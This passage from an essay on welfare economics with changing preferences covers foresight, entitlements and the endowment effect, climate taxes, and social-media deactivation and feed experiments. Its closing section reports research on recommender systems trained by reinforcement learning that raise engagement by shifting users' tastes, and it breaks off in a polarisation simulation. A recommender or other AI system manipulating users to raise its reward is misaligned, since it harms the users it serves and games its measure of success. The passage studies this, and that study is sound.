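Pollak's disagreement with Albert and Hahnel therefore depends on whether people foresee how their choices will change them and can act on it. Albert and Hahnel grant that nobody has knowledge this complete. They defend the assumption because they see welfare economics as the study of what rational people would do under different institutions, regardless of what real people do. This is a reasonable way to find out whether changing tastes are enough to make markets inefficient, and their answer is no. But Bowles's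 comparison with learning an accent seems closer to the truth for actual schools and employers. Children in particular don't choose the schools that form them, and a parent or official who chooses for them may have other aims.

Even perfect foresight would not be enough. Reaching the total of $20 means adding a gain by Iris's later tastes to a loss by her present ones, which assumes that she has a single ranking of whole lives, including lives in which she has different tastes. Becker and Murphy made the same assumption about advertisements. But Iris might foresee exactly how the lessons would change her and still not want them. A young socialist can predict that a career in banking would make him conservative, and count that as a reason to avoid it.

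In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), by Douglas Bernheim and three co-authors, people can adopt a new worldview, which then affects how they judge their experiences. A trait called mindset flexibility determines how a person evaluates the future when she expects her worldview to change. Someone with no flexibility judges the future entirely by her present worldview, while someone with complete flexibility judges it entirely by the one she expects to hold. Most people presumably fall in between.

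A stripped-down version with Iris shows why this matters. Let m be the weight she gives to her later outlook. Before the lessons, she values the future concert at 5(1 − m) + 45m dollars, or 5 + 40m. Taking the lessons and going to the concert is then worth

25 − 40 + (5 + 40m) − 10 = 40m − 20

so she takes the lessons only if m is more than one half. An Iris with m = 0.3 has perfect foresight and refuses. By her ranking at the time, the refusal is efficient. If her parents had sent her to the lessons anyway, she would have been glad of it a year later and would have put the gain at $20. She is in the same position as Ann, although nothing about the future has surprised her.

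The weight m is at least Iris's own, which makes it a more defensible baseline than one an analyst chooses. But m may depend on the same influences as her other tastes. A school that taught its pupils to keep an open mind would raise m, and would make them more likely to approve of whatever else it taught them.

### Judging the character itself

Some economists would rather judge the resulting character directly. Vipul Bhatt, Masao Ogaki and Yuichi Yaguchi proposed adding ideas from virtue ethics to welfare economics when preferences are endogenous. Their social objective combines the usual social welfare function, which depends on how well off people are by their own preferences, with a moral evaluation function, which scores the preferences themselves. In an earlier model by Bhatt and Ogaki, parents limit a child's spending so that she will grow up more patient. With a moral evaluation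 function, an economist could count her patience as good in itself, as well as for what it will let her buy.

This would give a change in tastes a value of its own, which none of the standard tests does. But it would conflict with the Pareto principle, as Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in a 2001 theorem. Suppose an official compares two school systems in a town of 1,000 people, and each person would be equally well off under either. The official prefers system A because it makes people more generous, and would give up $5,000 of the town's money for that. If each person then gets an extra $1 under system B, everyone prefers B, but the official still chooses A because the extra $1,000 is less than $5,000. The same argument applies to any method of evaluation that gives weight to something besides people's well-being, provided that everyone wants more of some good, such as money, and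 that a tiny amount of it has only a tiny effect on the official's judgement.

An official could avoid the theorem's conclusion by using character only to break exact ties, since a single dollar would then be enough to decide in favor of B. But exact ties almost never happen, so character would almost never affect the decision.

The theorem is less damaging when the schools also change how people rank the two systems. If the townspeople, like Ann, would come to prefer whichever system they had lived with, the official has no unanimous preference to violate until somebody chooses a baseline. The conflict remains when every ranking they might hold favours B. Kaplow and Shavell regard overriding people in such a case as a serious fault in any method. Someone who thinks that generosity matters for its own sake could reply that it matters more than a dollar per person.

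It is harder to say who should write the moral evaluation function. Gintis once suggested that psychological tests might one day identify a person's goals for her own development better than she could herself. Albert and Hahnel agree with much of his critique but reject this idea because they think people have a right to choose what kind of person to become. Letting a government write the function also carries a risk. The East German government, for example, had firm views about good character and could impose them through the schools it controlled.

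## Environmental rights and climate policy

A government can also change what people want without trying to, by deciding who owns what. When a factory's smoke drifts over its neighbours' houses, the law must either let the factory pollute or let the neighbours stop it. Sunstein (1993), in *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law*, argued that this decision affects how much each side values clean air. Neighbours with a legal right to clean air will often value it more than they would if the law sided with the factory.

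A legislature assigns rights over pollution even when it does nothing. If no law forbids a factory's smoke, the police will still arrest a neighbour who blocks its chimney, so the factory in effect has a right to pollute, which lawyers call an entitlement. To give the entitlement to whoever values it most, legislators would need to know how much people valued it before anyone had it, and Sunstein thinks that in many cases no such valuation exists.

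Sunstein's argument qualifies a result from the economist Ronald Coase. Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining costs nothing, a factory and its neighbours will end up with the same amount of smoke whether the law first gives the factory a right to pollute or the neighbours a right to clean air, because whoever values the right more will keep it or buy it. Sunstein accepts that the outcome will be efficient either way but doubts that it will be the same. If owning a right makes people value it more, the right will tend to stay with its first owner.

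### The price of a marsh

Sunstein cites a survey in which hunters said they would pay an average of $247 to prevent the loss of a duck habitat, but would demand at least $1,044 to accept it. Suppose a developer would gain $600 per hunter by draining the marsh where the ducks live.

If the hunters have a right to the marsh, the Kaldor test compares the developer's $600 with the $1,044 they would demand, and draining fails. If the developer has a right to drain it and someone proposes protecting it, the test compares the hunters' $247 with the $600 the developer would need in compensation, and protection fails too. The original allocation therefore stands in both cases. Under the Hicks test, both changes pass. Draining passes because the hunters would pay only $247 to prevent it, and protection passes because the developer would pay only $600 to prevent it, while the hunters would not give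 it up for less than $1,044. One test treats the marsh like Ann's service and the other treats it like Ben's, so a court could reach either decision by choosing the test.

The hunters' two figures do not prove that an entitlement changes anyone's tastes. Income limits what a person can pay but not what she can demand, and the economist Michael Hanemann showed that the gap can be large even with fixed tastes if the thing at stake has no close substitute. People may also dislike being responsible for a loss, and taking money for it may make them feel guilty in a way that declining to prevent it does not. In an experiment by Rebecca Boyce and colleagues, subjects knew that the experimenters would kill any small houseplant tree that nobody kept or bought. On average, they would pay $7.81 to save a tree but wanted $18.43 to let one die. Sunstein grants that explanations like these leave preferences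 unchanged, but he doesn't think they account for the whole gap.

### Mugs, and what practice does to the gap

The best-known evidence that ownership itself affects how much people value things comes from experiments with coffee mugs that Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published in 1990. In one of them, the median student who had just received a mug would not sell it for less than $7.12, while the median buyer would pay $2.87. A third group, who had no mug but could choose between one and cash, valued it at $3.12. Both this group and the sellers would leave with either a mug or money, so the gap between their valuations suggests that ownership made the difference. Economists call the extra value that people put on what they own the endowment effect.

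Knetsch found the same pattern without using prices. When students could choose between a mug and a chocolate bar, 56% took the chocolate. But 89% of those who started with a mug kept it, and only 10% of those who started with chocolate traded it for a mug.

In 2005, Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler showed that the gap between what buyers will pay for a mug and what sellers will accept depends heavily on the experimental procedure. They suspected that some subjects misunderstood the task, or asked high and bid low out of bargaining habit. When they explained the pricing rule carefully, gave subjects paid practice and kept their answers anonymous, the gap disappeared. It returned when they used a procedure closer to those of earlier studies. A valuation that changes after a few practice rounds looks more like a measurement problem, as with the pre-ticked box on Ann's form, than a change of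 taste. Sunstein had reported in 1993 that repeated trading narrows the gap in some studies but rarely eliminates it.

A mug that a student has held for ten minutes is a poor model of a right that a community has held for decades. Sunstein suggests that laws against sexual harassment changed attitudes as well as behaviour. He also discusses an American air pollution programme under which places that met the national standards in 1977 must not let their air deteriorate, even if it would still be very clean. The programme had broad appeal, while attempts to make air cleaner often met strong opposition. We would expect this if people regard the air they already have as theirs. But politicians from states with dirty air also had a selfish reason to support the programme, since it discouraged factories from moving to cleaner states.

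### When a price changes the motive

Climate policy raises the same problem on a larger scale, because a policy that lasts for decades can change what people eat, how they travel and what they think of both. Mattauch, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *The economics of climate change with endogenous preferences*, collect evidence that pricing pollution can weaken people's own wish to avoid polluting (crowding out) or strengthen it (crowding in).

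In one study, a carbon price of £19 a tonne on food crowded out so much goodwill that offsetting the loss would have required raising the price by up to £48 a tonne. In another, people became much less willing to accept a nuclear waste site when they were offered money for it. This is a problem for compensation tests, which depend only on whether the winners could pay the losers, because here the offer itself changed what the losers thought of the site.

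Other evidence suggests crowding in. Ireland's tax on plastic bags seems to have strengthened environmental values. In Sweden and British Columbia, drivers responded more to a carbon tax than to an equal rise in the price of petrol. They may have come to care more about emissions, but they may just have noticed the tax more because it was in the news.

### A tax worked through

Mattauch and colleagues model these effects with a consumer who buys a clean good C and a dirty good D. Her satisfaction is

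u = [(aC)^γ + ((1 − a)D)^γ]^(1/γ)

where a measures how much she appreciates the clean good and γ, which is between 0 and 1, how easily she can replace one good with the other. A tax τ on the dirty good also changes her tastes, so that a = a₀ + βτ. If β is positive the tax crowds in a liking for clean goods, and if it is negative the tax crowds it out.

Suppose Jack spends $100 a week, both goods cost $1 a unit to make, and the government gives the tax revenue back. With γ = ½ and a₀ = 0.3, values that Mattauch and colleagues use in a simulation, he buys

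C/D = (1 + τ)² × a/(1 − a)

Without a tax, Jack buys 30 clean units and 70 dirty ones. The government's climate target requires him to buy 50 of each. In the table, the cost to Jack is the weekly income he could lose at the old prices and still be as well off as he is under the tax. This cost leaves out any benefit from lower emissions.

| Effect of the tax on Jack's tastes | Tax needed per dirty unit | Weekly cost, initial tastes | Weekly cost, later tastes |
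|---|---|---|---|
| None (β = 0) | $0.53 | $4.17 | $4.17 |
| Crowding in (β = 0.1) | $0.39 | $4.17 | $2.65 |
| Crowding out (β = −0.1) | $1.00 | $4.17 | $10.00 |

Mattauch and colleagues prove that the pattern in the second column holds generally when the two goods are substitutes. Crowding in lowers the tax needed to reach a given target, and crowding out raises it. Crowding out can also make a target unreachable. At the strength assumed here, no tax could get Jack to buy more than about 1.1 clean units for every dirty one, because beyond a certain point the resentment caused by a higher tax outweighs the effect of the higher price. The model assumes that small taxes have small, proportional effects on tastes, so its predictions about very high taxes are less reliable.

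The policy costs the same in every row by Jack's initial tastes, because he ends up with the same basket, but its cost varies nearly fourfold by his later tastes. If the cut in emissions is worth $3 a week and the tax crowds in, the policy fails a cost-benefit test by initial tastes and passes by later ones. If the cut is worth $7 and the tax crowds out, the results are reversed. Mattauch and Hepburn (2016), in *Climate policy when preferences are endogenous*, argue that climate models overestimate the cost of cutting emissions if they ignore shifts in taste towards low-carbon goods. The table supports this only if the cost is judged by later tastes, and by that standard, models that ignore changes in taste underestimate the cost when taxes crowd out.

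### What the best tax would be

So far the emissions target has been fixed. To find the best level of emissions, economists usually recommend a Pigouvian tax, which equals the damage done by each unit of pollution. Suppose that each dirty unit does 53 cents of damage and that, by Jack's initial tastes, the best basket is then 50 units of each good. If the tax crowds in, shifting his tastes away from the dirty good, 39 cents is enough to reach that basket, and 53 cents makes him buy too little of the dirty good. By the tastes he has under the tax, 53 cents is right, because he then pays the full cost of each dirty unit and decides whether it is worth it. The recommended tax is about a quarter lower when his initial tastes are the baseline.

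Mattauch and colleagues reach a different rule because they also ask which tastes would be best for people to have. They show that the ordinary Pigouvian tax is then optimal only if it changes people's appreciation of the clean good by exactly the right amount. If the change is too small, the government should set the tax above the damage that pollution causes.

This rule depends on comparing Jack's satisfaction under different tastes, which Fisher and Shell ruled out. Mattauch and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is "heroic", and suggest that it could rest on meta-preferences or on treating satisfaction as measurable. They also note that caring more about clean goods could raise or lower a person's satisfaction, since he may think better of himself for buying them or become miserable about the pollution that remains.

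### Railways, motorways and the people who will use them

Railways and motorways shape a city for generations, whereas a tax can be repealed. In a study that Mattauch and colleagues cite, Rachel Weinberger and Frank Goetzke found that Americans who moved from a city with good public transport to one built around the car tended to own fewer cars than their new neighbours. This resembles Atkin's finding about migrants and food in India, and it has a similar weakness, since people who never much wanted a car may have chosen to live near a subway. Another study is less open to that objection because people can't choose when they reach driving age. It found that Americans who reached that age during the 1979 oil crisis were less likely to drive to work in 2000.

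In the infrastructure model of Mattauch and colleagues, one generation pays for a low-carbon transport network and the next uses it. If growing up with the network makes people fonder of clean transport, the network is worth more to them than a study that assumes fixed tastes would suggest, and the city should invest more. The argument is sound, but someone could use the same reasoning to justify motorways. Emissions count against motorways, but a city that builds them will probably raise people who like driving, so a study based on today's tastes will undervalue them too.

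Mattauch and Hepburn describe a planner choosing between a district designed for electric cars and one designed for walking, cycling and public transport. Renewable energy would power both, so she can't decide based on emissions. Each design would suit some people better than others, and residents would probably come to like whichever one they lived with. The planner could ask today's residents what they would like to become used to, but she can't ask people who haven't been born.

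### Whether to stop weighing costs and benefits

Economists often estimate the right price of carbon with integrated assessment models, which combine simple models of the climate and the economy to compare the cost of cutting emissions with the damage avoided. In *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change* (2021, revised 2022), Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor argue that these models' method rests on "flawed foundations". They think the flaws matter most for climate change because the risks are immense and an adequate response would transform the economy.

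Stern and colleagues give changing tastes as one reason to use decision rules other than cost-benefit analysis for climate policy, such as precautionary ones. Cost-benefit analysis works best for a small project that leaves everything else unchanged, including the people affected. Climate policy covers many decades and alters how people live, so there is less reason to expect the preferences analysts measure today to last until the benefits arrive. Under a precautionary rule, a government might first set a limit on warming that avoids the worst risks, then look for the best way to stay within it.

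This would remove one use of preferences from the analysis, since nobody would have to put a price on catastrophe. But the government would still have to compare ways of meeting the limit, and the table shows that the cost of meeting a target can depend on whose tastes count. Critics of cost-benefit analysis can also make too much of changing tastes. If the cut in emissions were worth $15 a week to people like Jack, the tax would pass the cost-benefit test under every set of tastes in the table. The size and uncertainty of the damage therefore seem a stronger reason for precaution than changes in taste, which matter most when costs and benefits are close.

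### The search for true preferences

Another response is to keep cost-benefit analysis but base it on what people truly want, which may differ from what they choose. Behavioural economists developed this idea for people whose choices depend on seemingly irrelevant things, such as whether the cake or the fruit comes first in a cafeteria. In its simplest form, it splits a person's observed valuation of an option x in circumstances f into a true valuation and a bias:

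U(x, f) = V(x) + b(x, f)

If an economist knows enough about b, she can subtract it and use V to judge policies. Suppose an efficient boiler has equal chances of saving its owner €1,500 and losing her €1,000. If the owner feels losses twice as strongly as gains, the boiler is worth ½ × 1,500 − ½ × 2,000, or −€250, to her. If the government then bans all other boilers, the efficient one becomes normal, she stops thinking of its risks as losses, and its value to her rises to €250. A method that Han Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed in 2001 would estimate her aversion to losses from her choices and remove it, so the boiler would be valued at €250 both before and after the ban.

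Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected in 2016 that this picture of the mind has no basis in psychology. It assumes that everybody contains an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, and that separate mechanisms distort those preferences when the person chooses. If the same mental processes produce all of a person's choices, removing the influence of some of them does not reveal truer preferences. An economist who wants to correct the duck hunters' bias must first decide whether the mistake lies in the $247 or the $1,044, and she cannot determine this from their answers.

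*Preferences versus opportunities* (2022) describes how some critics would rather judge policies by the opportunities they offer than by preferences of any kind. This avoids assuming an inner agent, but most environmental policies remove some opportunities and create others. Closing a street to cars removes the chance to drive down it and creates the chance to sit outside in quiet, and it is hard to say which opportunity is larger without asking what people want.

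Other writers defend the search for better preferences without assuming an inner agent. Some suggest relying on whichever preference best fits the rest of a person's attitudes. If a man always takes cake at lunch but regrets it, and is training for a marathon, his occasional preference for fruit fits better. Others would rely on his values, meaning fairly stable commitments that he treats as reasons to act.

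*Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026), an article by Lukas Beck in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, argues that both approaches may work for cafeterias but not for large interventions, such as rebuilding a city, which can also change people's values. Beck had previously defended a version of the first approach. His main example is Ljubljana, which announced a plan in 2007 that included closing the city centre to cars. Many residents protested, but approval was high once the cars had gone. They may have learned that the shops would survive. If their tastes changed, though, other attitudes may have changed with them, such as how much they like being outdoors or how much they mind a longer journey to work. An economist who looks for the preference that fits a resident's other attitudes might then pick opposition before the closure and approval after it.

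Mattauch and Hepburn also consider looking for more fundamental preferences, such as comfort, reliability and privacy. A new tram might change how people like to travel without changing their wish for a comfortable journey. These preferences are probably more stable, but they don't settle most practical questions. A planner who knows that people want comfort and privacy still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and the balance between them could also shift over a century.

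### Preferences as imprecise evidence

Beck proposes treating a person's preference as imprecise, rather than looking for one true preference, when her valuation varies with her circumstances and there is no good reason to dismiss any of the answers. The boiler is then worth somewhere between −€250 and €250 to its owner. He borrows the idea from work on probability, where a careful adviser might say that a student has a 3% to 10% chance of getting an academic job and refuse to be more exact.

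A range that runs from a loss to a gain does not settle whether a government should ban the other boilers. Beck therefore adds Hausman and McPherson's view that preferences are evidence of welfare. He supports it with the philosopher Richard Kraut's argument that something is good for a person because of what it is like, not because she wants it. If preferences are only evidence, an economist may combine them with other evidence, such as a trial that measured how households fared after getting the new boilers.

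Climate policy offers plenty of evidence beyond people's preferences. Mattauch and colleagues cite an estimate that a worldwide shift towards more plant-based diets, in line with standard dietary guidelines, would reduce deaths by 6–10% by 2050 and emissions from food by 29–70%. If people's valuations of a meat tax ranged from a loss to a gain depending on the circumstances, a government could count the health benefits in the tax's favour. But to guard against paternalism, Beck lets such evidence decide only within the range of people's preferences. If people would reject a policy under all the circumstances considered, he thinks the government should not impose it on welfare grounds, even if it looked good for their health.

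This gives economists a way to proceed when no single baseline is available, and it shows where a judgement from outside people's preferences enters. But "imprecise" may not be the right word for the protesters in Ljubljana, who may have been quite sure that they wanted to keep their cars and, two years later, quite sure that they did not. Beck admits that he is redescribing the problem, but defends doing so because it is useful.

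A policy can also affect whether Beck's rule excludes it. If closing the city centre to cars had changed nobody's mind, the residents' valuations would all have been negative and the rule would have excluded the closure. Because the closure won residents over, the range of valuations came to include positive values, which leaves officials free to decide on other grounds. The more thoroughly a policy changes people's tastes, the more freedom its planners have to call it an improvement. Beck would exclude preferences that people form under misleading conditions, which should disqualify those produced by a dishonest campaign, but not the approval of people who have simply got used to a city without cars.

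## Social media experiments on what users value

Researchers can run experiments on social media use because one person can leave a platform for a month while everyone else stays. They can't bring the cars back to half of Ljubljana to see whether people there still want them gone. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections, and asked them both before and after how much they would need to be paid to stay off it.

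### A month without Facebook

The study recruited 2,743 users through advertisements on Facebook. Each participant named the smallest payment for which she would deactivate her account for four weeks. A computer had already set an offer that she couldn't see. If the offer was at least as high as her price, she received the full offer and had to deactivate her account. Otherwise she kept her account and received nothing. Her answer could not change the size of the offer, so she had no reason to exaggerate. Overstating her price could lose her a payment she would have welcomed, and understating it could commit her to leaving for less than Facebook was worth to her. The answers therefore measure willingness to accept. The median was $100 and the mean $180.

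Nearly every offer was either $102 or nothing. About 61% of participants had asked for less than $102. Which of them left depended only on chance, so the researchers could compare those who left with those who stayed.

Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent watching television alone or seeing friends and family. People who left knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, a small improvement. Several weeks after the experiment, they were still using Facebook's mobile app about 22% less than the people who had stayed. They also wanted up to 14% less money to leave for another four weeks.

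At the original mean of $180, Facebook's estimated 172 million American users would get a consumer surplus of about $31 billion from four weeks of the service. If every user valued it 14% less, the mean would be $155 and the total $26.6 billion. The totals differ by $4.3 billion, but the choice of valuation would change the result of a cost-benefit test only for a policy whose benefits were between $155 and $180 per user.

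The lower total is also an extrapolation, because the comparison excluded people who asked for more than $102, and nobody knows whether a month away would have changed their price too. These people account for at least 65% of the original surplus, since the other 61% of users can have contributed no more than $62 to the mean of $180. Allcott and colleagues conclude in the published abstract that traditional measures may overstate consumer surplus, while in another version they wrote that any bias was probably minor compared with the surplus; a fall of one-seventh is consistent with both statements.

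### Why the price might have fallen

A month away from Facebook might have weakened a habit, taught people that they could enjoy life without it, or changed their tastes. Any of these would lower both the price people put on Facebook and their later use of it, but what should happen afterwards and what an economist should conclude depend on which explanation is right.

| Explanation | Price once people are back on Facebook | Valuation an economist should use |
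|---|---|---|
| A habit faded | Rises again as the habit returns | Each is right for someone with that history |
| People learned something | Stays low | The later one |
| Tastes changed | Stays low | Neither, until someone chooses a baseline |

Prices collected several months after people returned to Facebook would help to separate habit from learning and a change of taste. To tell the last two apart, researchers could look at people who had already taken a long break from Facebook. They had less to learn from another break, just as households that had eaten Yoplait 150 had little to learn from its advertisements. If the price fell as much for people who had taken a break before as for everyone else, learning would be an unlikely explanation.

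The second price is also hard to interpret because it was for a second month away from Facebook, which was a different option from a first month for people who had just left. They had already told their friends how else to reach them and found other ways to spend their evenings. Part of the fall in price may therefore have happened because a second month away was easier, without any change in preferences.

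### Habit and temptation

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured habit separately from self-control problems, by which they mean using an app more than one would have chosen in advance. In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed software on their phones that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers offered a random quarter of them $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Independently, they let a random 60% set daily limits on their own apps, which in most cases participants could not override immediately.

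If people still use the apps less after the payments stop, their past use must affect what they want now. The limits are evidence of temptation because nobody earned anything by setting them, and someone who expects to use her phone exactly as much as she would like has no reason to limit her use.

The payments cut daily use by 56 minutes while they lasted, by 19 minutes over the next three weeks, and by 12 minutes over the three weeks after that. The limits cut daily use by 22 minutes over 12 weeks, and 78% of the people who could set limits chose ones that restricted their use.

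In the model, a stock of habit s builds up from use x and decays over time:

s_{t+1} = ρ(s_t + x_t)

A rough calculation shows how habit increases the use that temptation causes. Let each unit of habit add k minutes to daily use, and let ρ be the share of current habit and use that carries over into the next period's habit. A cut of 56 minutes lowers the next period's habit by 56ρ and its use by kρ × 56. Use fell by 19 minutes, so kρ is about 0.34. One period later, the gap in use is (ρ + kρ) × 19, because part of the old gap in habit survives and the 19 minutes add to it. That gap was 12 minutes, so ρ is about 0.29. When use is steady, habit then accounts for kρ/(1 − ρ), or 0.48 minutes, of every minute of use. Temptation that at first adds 22 minutes a day would eventually add 22/(1 − 0.48), or about 42. The full model, which also accounts for how far people look ahead, gives 48 minutes,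 or 31% of all use of these apps.

This suggests that habit explains at least some of the fall in Facebook's price. These participants drifted back towards their old use, which would be unexpected if they had simply learned that they preferred less time on their phones.

The experiment also bears on Pollak's disagreement with Albert and Hahnel about foresight. Participants predicted fairly accurately how much less they would use the apps after the payments ended, so they understood that use is habit-forming. But they knew about the payments three weeks ahead, and someone who fully accounted for habit would have started cutting down at once to make the later cuts easier. Their response was at most small, about 12% of what the model predicts for such a person. Albert and Hahnel's efficiency result does not cover Pollak's smoker, who failed to foresee the habit. It does not cover these participants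 either, because they acted as though they hadn't foreseen it.

Even when lasting tastes stay the same, temptation makes it unclear which preference to use as the baseline. Someone who sets a limit at breakfast may resent it at eleven that night. The 31% figure uses the breakfast preference, and participants gave some support for this by forgoing an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. A smoker might similarly pay to be free of cigarettes, although the participants were paying to restrain their behaviour rather than to change what they liked. A surplus estimate based on how much people use the apps would count the unwanted 48 minutes as a benefit.

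The estimates come from volunteers during the first months of the pandemic, and the long-run figure depends on the model's assumptions. The experiment also left the apps unchanged, so it can't show how much of the temptation comes from their design. Courts have had to consider that question, and Brookings (2026) reports that Meta and Google were found liable in *K.G.M. v. Meta et al.* in March 2026 for deliberately designing addictive platforms.

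### Staying because everyone else does

A platform can make its users worse off without changing anyone's tastes. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this with college students who used TikTok and Instagram. As in the Facebook study, they asked how much each student would need to be paid to leave while other students stayed. They also asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone including themselves to leave.

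In the 2023 draft, Bursztyn and colleagues reported that students wanted an average of $59 to stop using TikTok for four weeks, but would pay an average of $28 for everyone on campus, including themselves, to stop. The figures for Instagram were $47 and $10. A student who gave the average TikTok answers has a consistent ranking. She most prefers a campus without TikTok, then one where everyone including her uses it, then one where everyone except her uses it. Compared with the second, the first is worth $28 more to her and the third $59 less. The standard measure compares only the last two, so it gives a surplus of $59, even though she is $28 worse off than she would be on a campus without TikTok.

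The $87 difference between these answers is the harm of being left out when everyone else is on the app, measured in dollars. TikTok's popularity creates that harm, and the standard measure counts avoiding it as a benefit of TikTok. Efficiency tests can handle an externality like this without choosing between old and new tastes. If TikTok earned $10 per student over the four weeks, closing it for everyone would pass the Kaldor test, because students could compensate the company out of the $28 each would pay for the closure, even though no student would leave alone for less than $59.

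The same problem affects the $31 billion estimate for Facebook. Each participant named a price for leaving while her friends stayed, so the sum of those prices does not measure what Americans would lose if Facebook disappeared. The error could be much larger than the 14% of the estimate that depends on when researchers asked. Facebook's true value could even be negative, though results for students on TikTok can't establish that for Facebook's users in general.

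The students had probably never spent a month on a campus where nobody used TikTok, so the $28 is partly a forecast. If such a month changed their tastes, an analyst would again have to choose which valuation to use. But the trap doesn't depend on their tastes changing, and an analyst who treated every regretted product as evidence of manipulated tastes would miss it.

### Leaving Facebook and Instagram in 2020

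Before the 2020 presidential election, academics working with Meta ran larger deactivation experiments with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid some participants to leave for six weeks and compared them with others who left for one week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for those who left Facebook for six weeks and by 0.041 for those who left Instagram for six weeks. These gains are even smaller than the one in 2018, but they make it less likely that the earlier result was due to chance.

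The political effects were mostly close to zero. Unlike in 2018, leaving Facebook did not measurably reduce polarisation. It seemed to reduce self-reported net votes for Donald Trump, but the effect missed the statistical significance threshold the researchers had set in advance, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) note in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

Another experiment from the same election kept people on Facebook and Instagram but replaced the algorithmic feed, which selects and orders posts for each user, with a chronological one. Users spent less time on the platforms, yet their political attitudes did not detectably change. Gauthier and colleagues saw that the algorithm might have no political effect, or might already have had one that persists after the feed is replaced.

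### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, researchers ran an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, which let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. They recruited American users through the polling company YouGov, without X's involvement. At the start, 76% used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds, with equal probability, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 also completed the last. About 85% reported using their assigned feed always or most of the time.

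The table gives average results in per cent at the end of the experiment. The first row is the share of each person's policy priorities that matched issues Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime.

| | Chronological throughout | Chronological, then algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Algorithmic, then chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
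| Considers investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's answers 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Switching it off left their answers almost unchanged, with an estimated effect of 0.02 standard deviations on the same index. The reported P value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which is well above the −0.12 needed to fully reverse the effect of switching it on. Neither switch affected which party people identified with, or affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

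A plausible explanation is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. It showed users more conservative posts, more posts by political activists and fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched it on began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in a chronological feed. After the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

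But the people in the experiment who switched the algorithm off were different from those who switched it on, and most of them had presumably used it for a long time. Those who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and were on average older and more educated. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics and still found the asymmetry, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it. A more direct test would take people who had just spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed and return a random half of them to the chronological one.

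The effects also depend on how a feed ranks posts. In a 2025 study that Gauthier and colleagues cite, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in X's algorithmic feed. This changed affective polarisation, which X's own algorithm had not affected.

### A baseline that switching off can't restore

If the asymmetry is real, an analyst can't recover people's initial preferences by removing the technology and asking again, because a person who has left the algorithmic feed still follows the accounts she found there. The analyst needs a survey from before people used the feed or a comparison group that never used it, though even that group may read posts by people who did.

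A one-way change also makes the order of decisions matter more. If Ben's old tastes return whenever his service is withdrawn, each reversal can pass the test again, but if they never return, the first few weeks of use can determine the preferences that every later survey measures. A regulator who waits until a feed has millions of users can measure how much they would lose without it, but can no longer survey them before they have used it. Trying the feed on a random sample first would preserve the chance to survey everyone else beforehand.

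These points would apply directly if the experiment had measured tastes, but most of its questions concerned politics. Whether a criminal investigation undermines the rule of law is partly a question of fact, so an answer can be wrong, unlike a preference for coffee over tea. A user who changes her answer may have acquired new information, true or false, while her preferences stayed the same. Her policy priorities are closer to preferences, but they too depend on what she believes about crime or inflation.

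Political attitudes also matter mainly for what they lead a government to do to other people. If Helen comes to like coffee, her neighbours are barely affected, but a voter who changes her mind about the war in Ukraine helps decide a policy that affects people who have never used X. The study did not measure what anyone would pay for such a policy, so it can't show that a cost-benefit test would have given a different answer. Switching the algorithm on raised users' engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, with no detectable effect on their well-being. An economist who valued the feed by how much people used it would record a gain and leave out the political change.

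## Measuring how a recommender shifts its users' preferences

The X experiment measured a feed's effects on people who were already using it. A company choosing between new feeds would rather know these effects beforehand, especially if it trains the feeds to maximise engagement, such as clicks or viewing time, over weeks instead of post by post. Some users are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because there is more content to suit them or because they have stronger tastes. A recommender can therefore raise engagement either by finding better posts for its users or by making them easier to satisfy.

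The second can happen without anyone intending it. Companies can train recommenders by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns to repeat those that bring the highest total reward. If showing a post earns few clicks today but makes a user click more for the rest of the month, training will make the recommender more likely to show it. Helen's patient seller had to plan his ten steps, but training can find such a path by trial and error. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to scoring a system by the sum of people's satisfaction as they judge it at each moment, because the system can then raise its score by changing how they judge.

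### When it pays to change the user

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a recommender that shows each user 30 posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. At the start, a strongly left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Drawing on research into polarisation, they assumed that seeing posts from the opposing side makes partisan users click on more posts from their own side, up to 75% of them.

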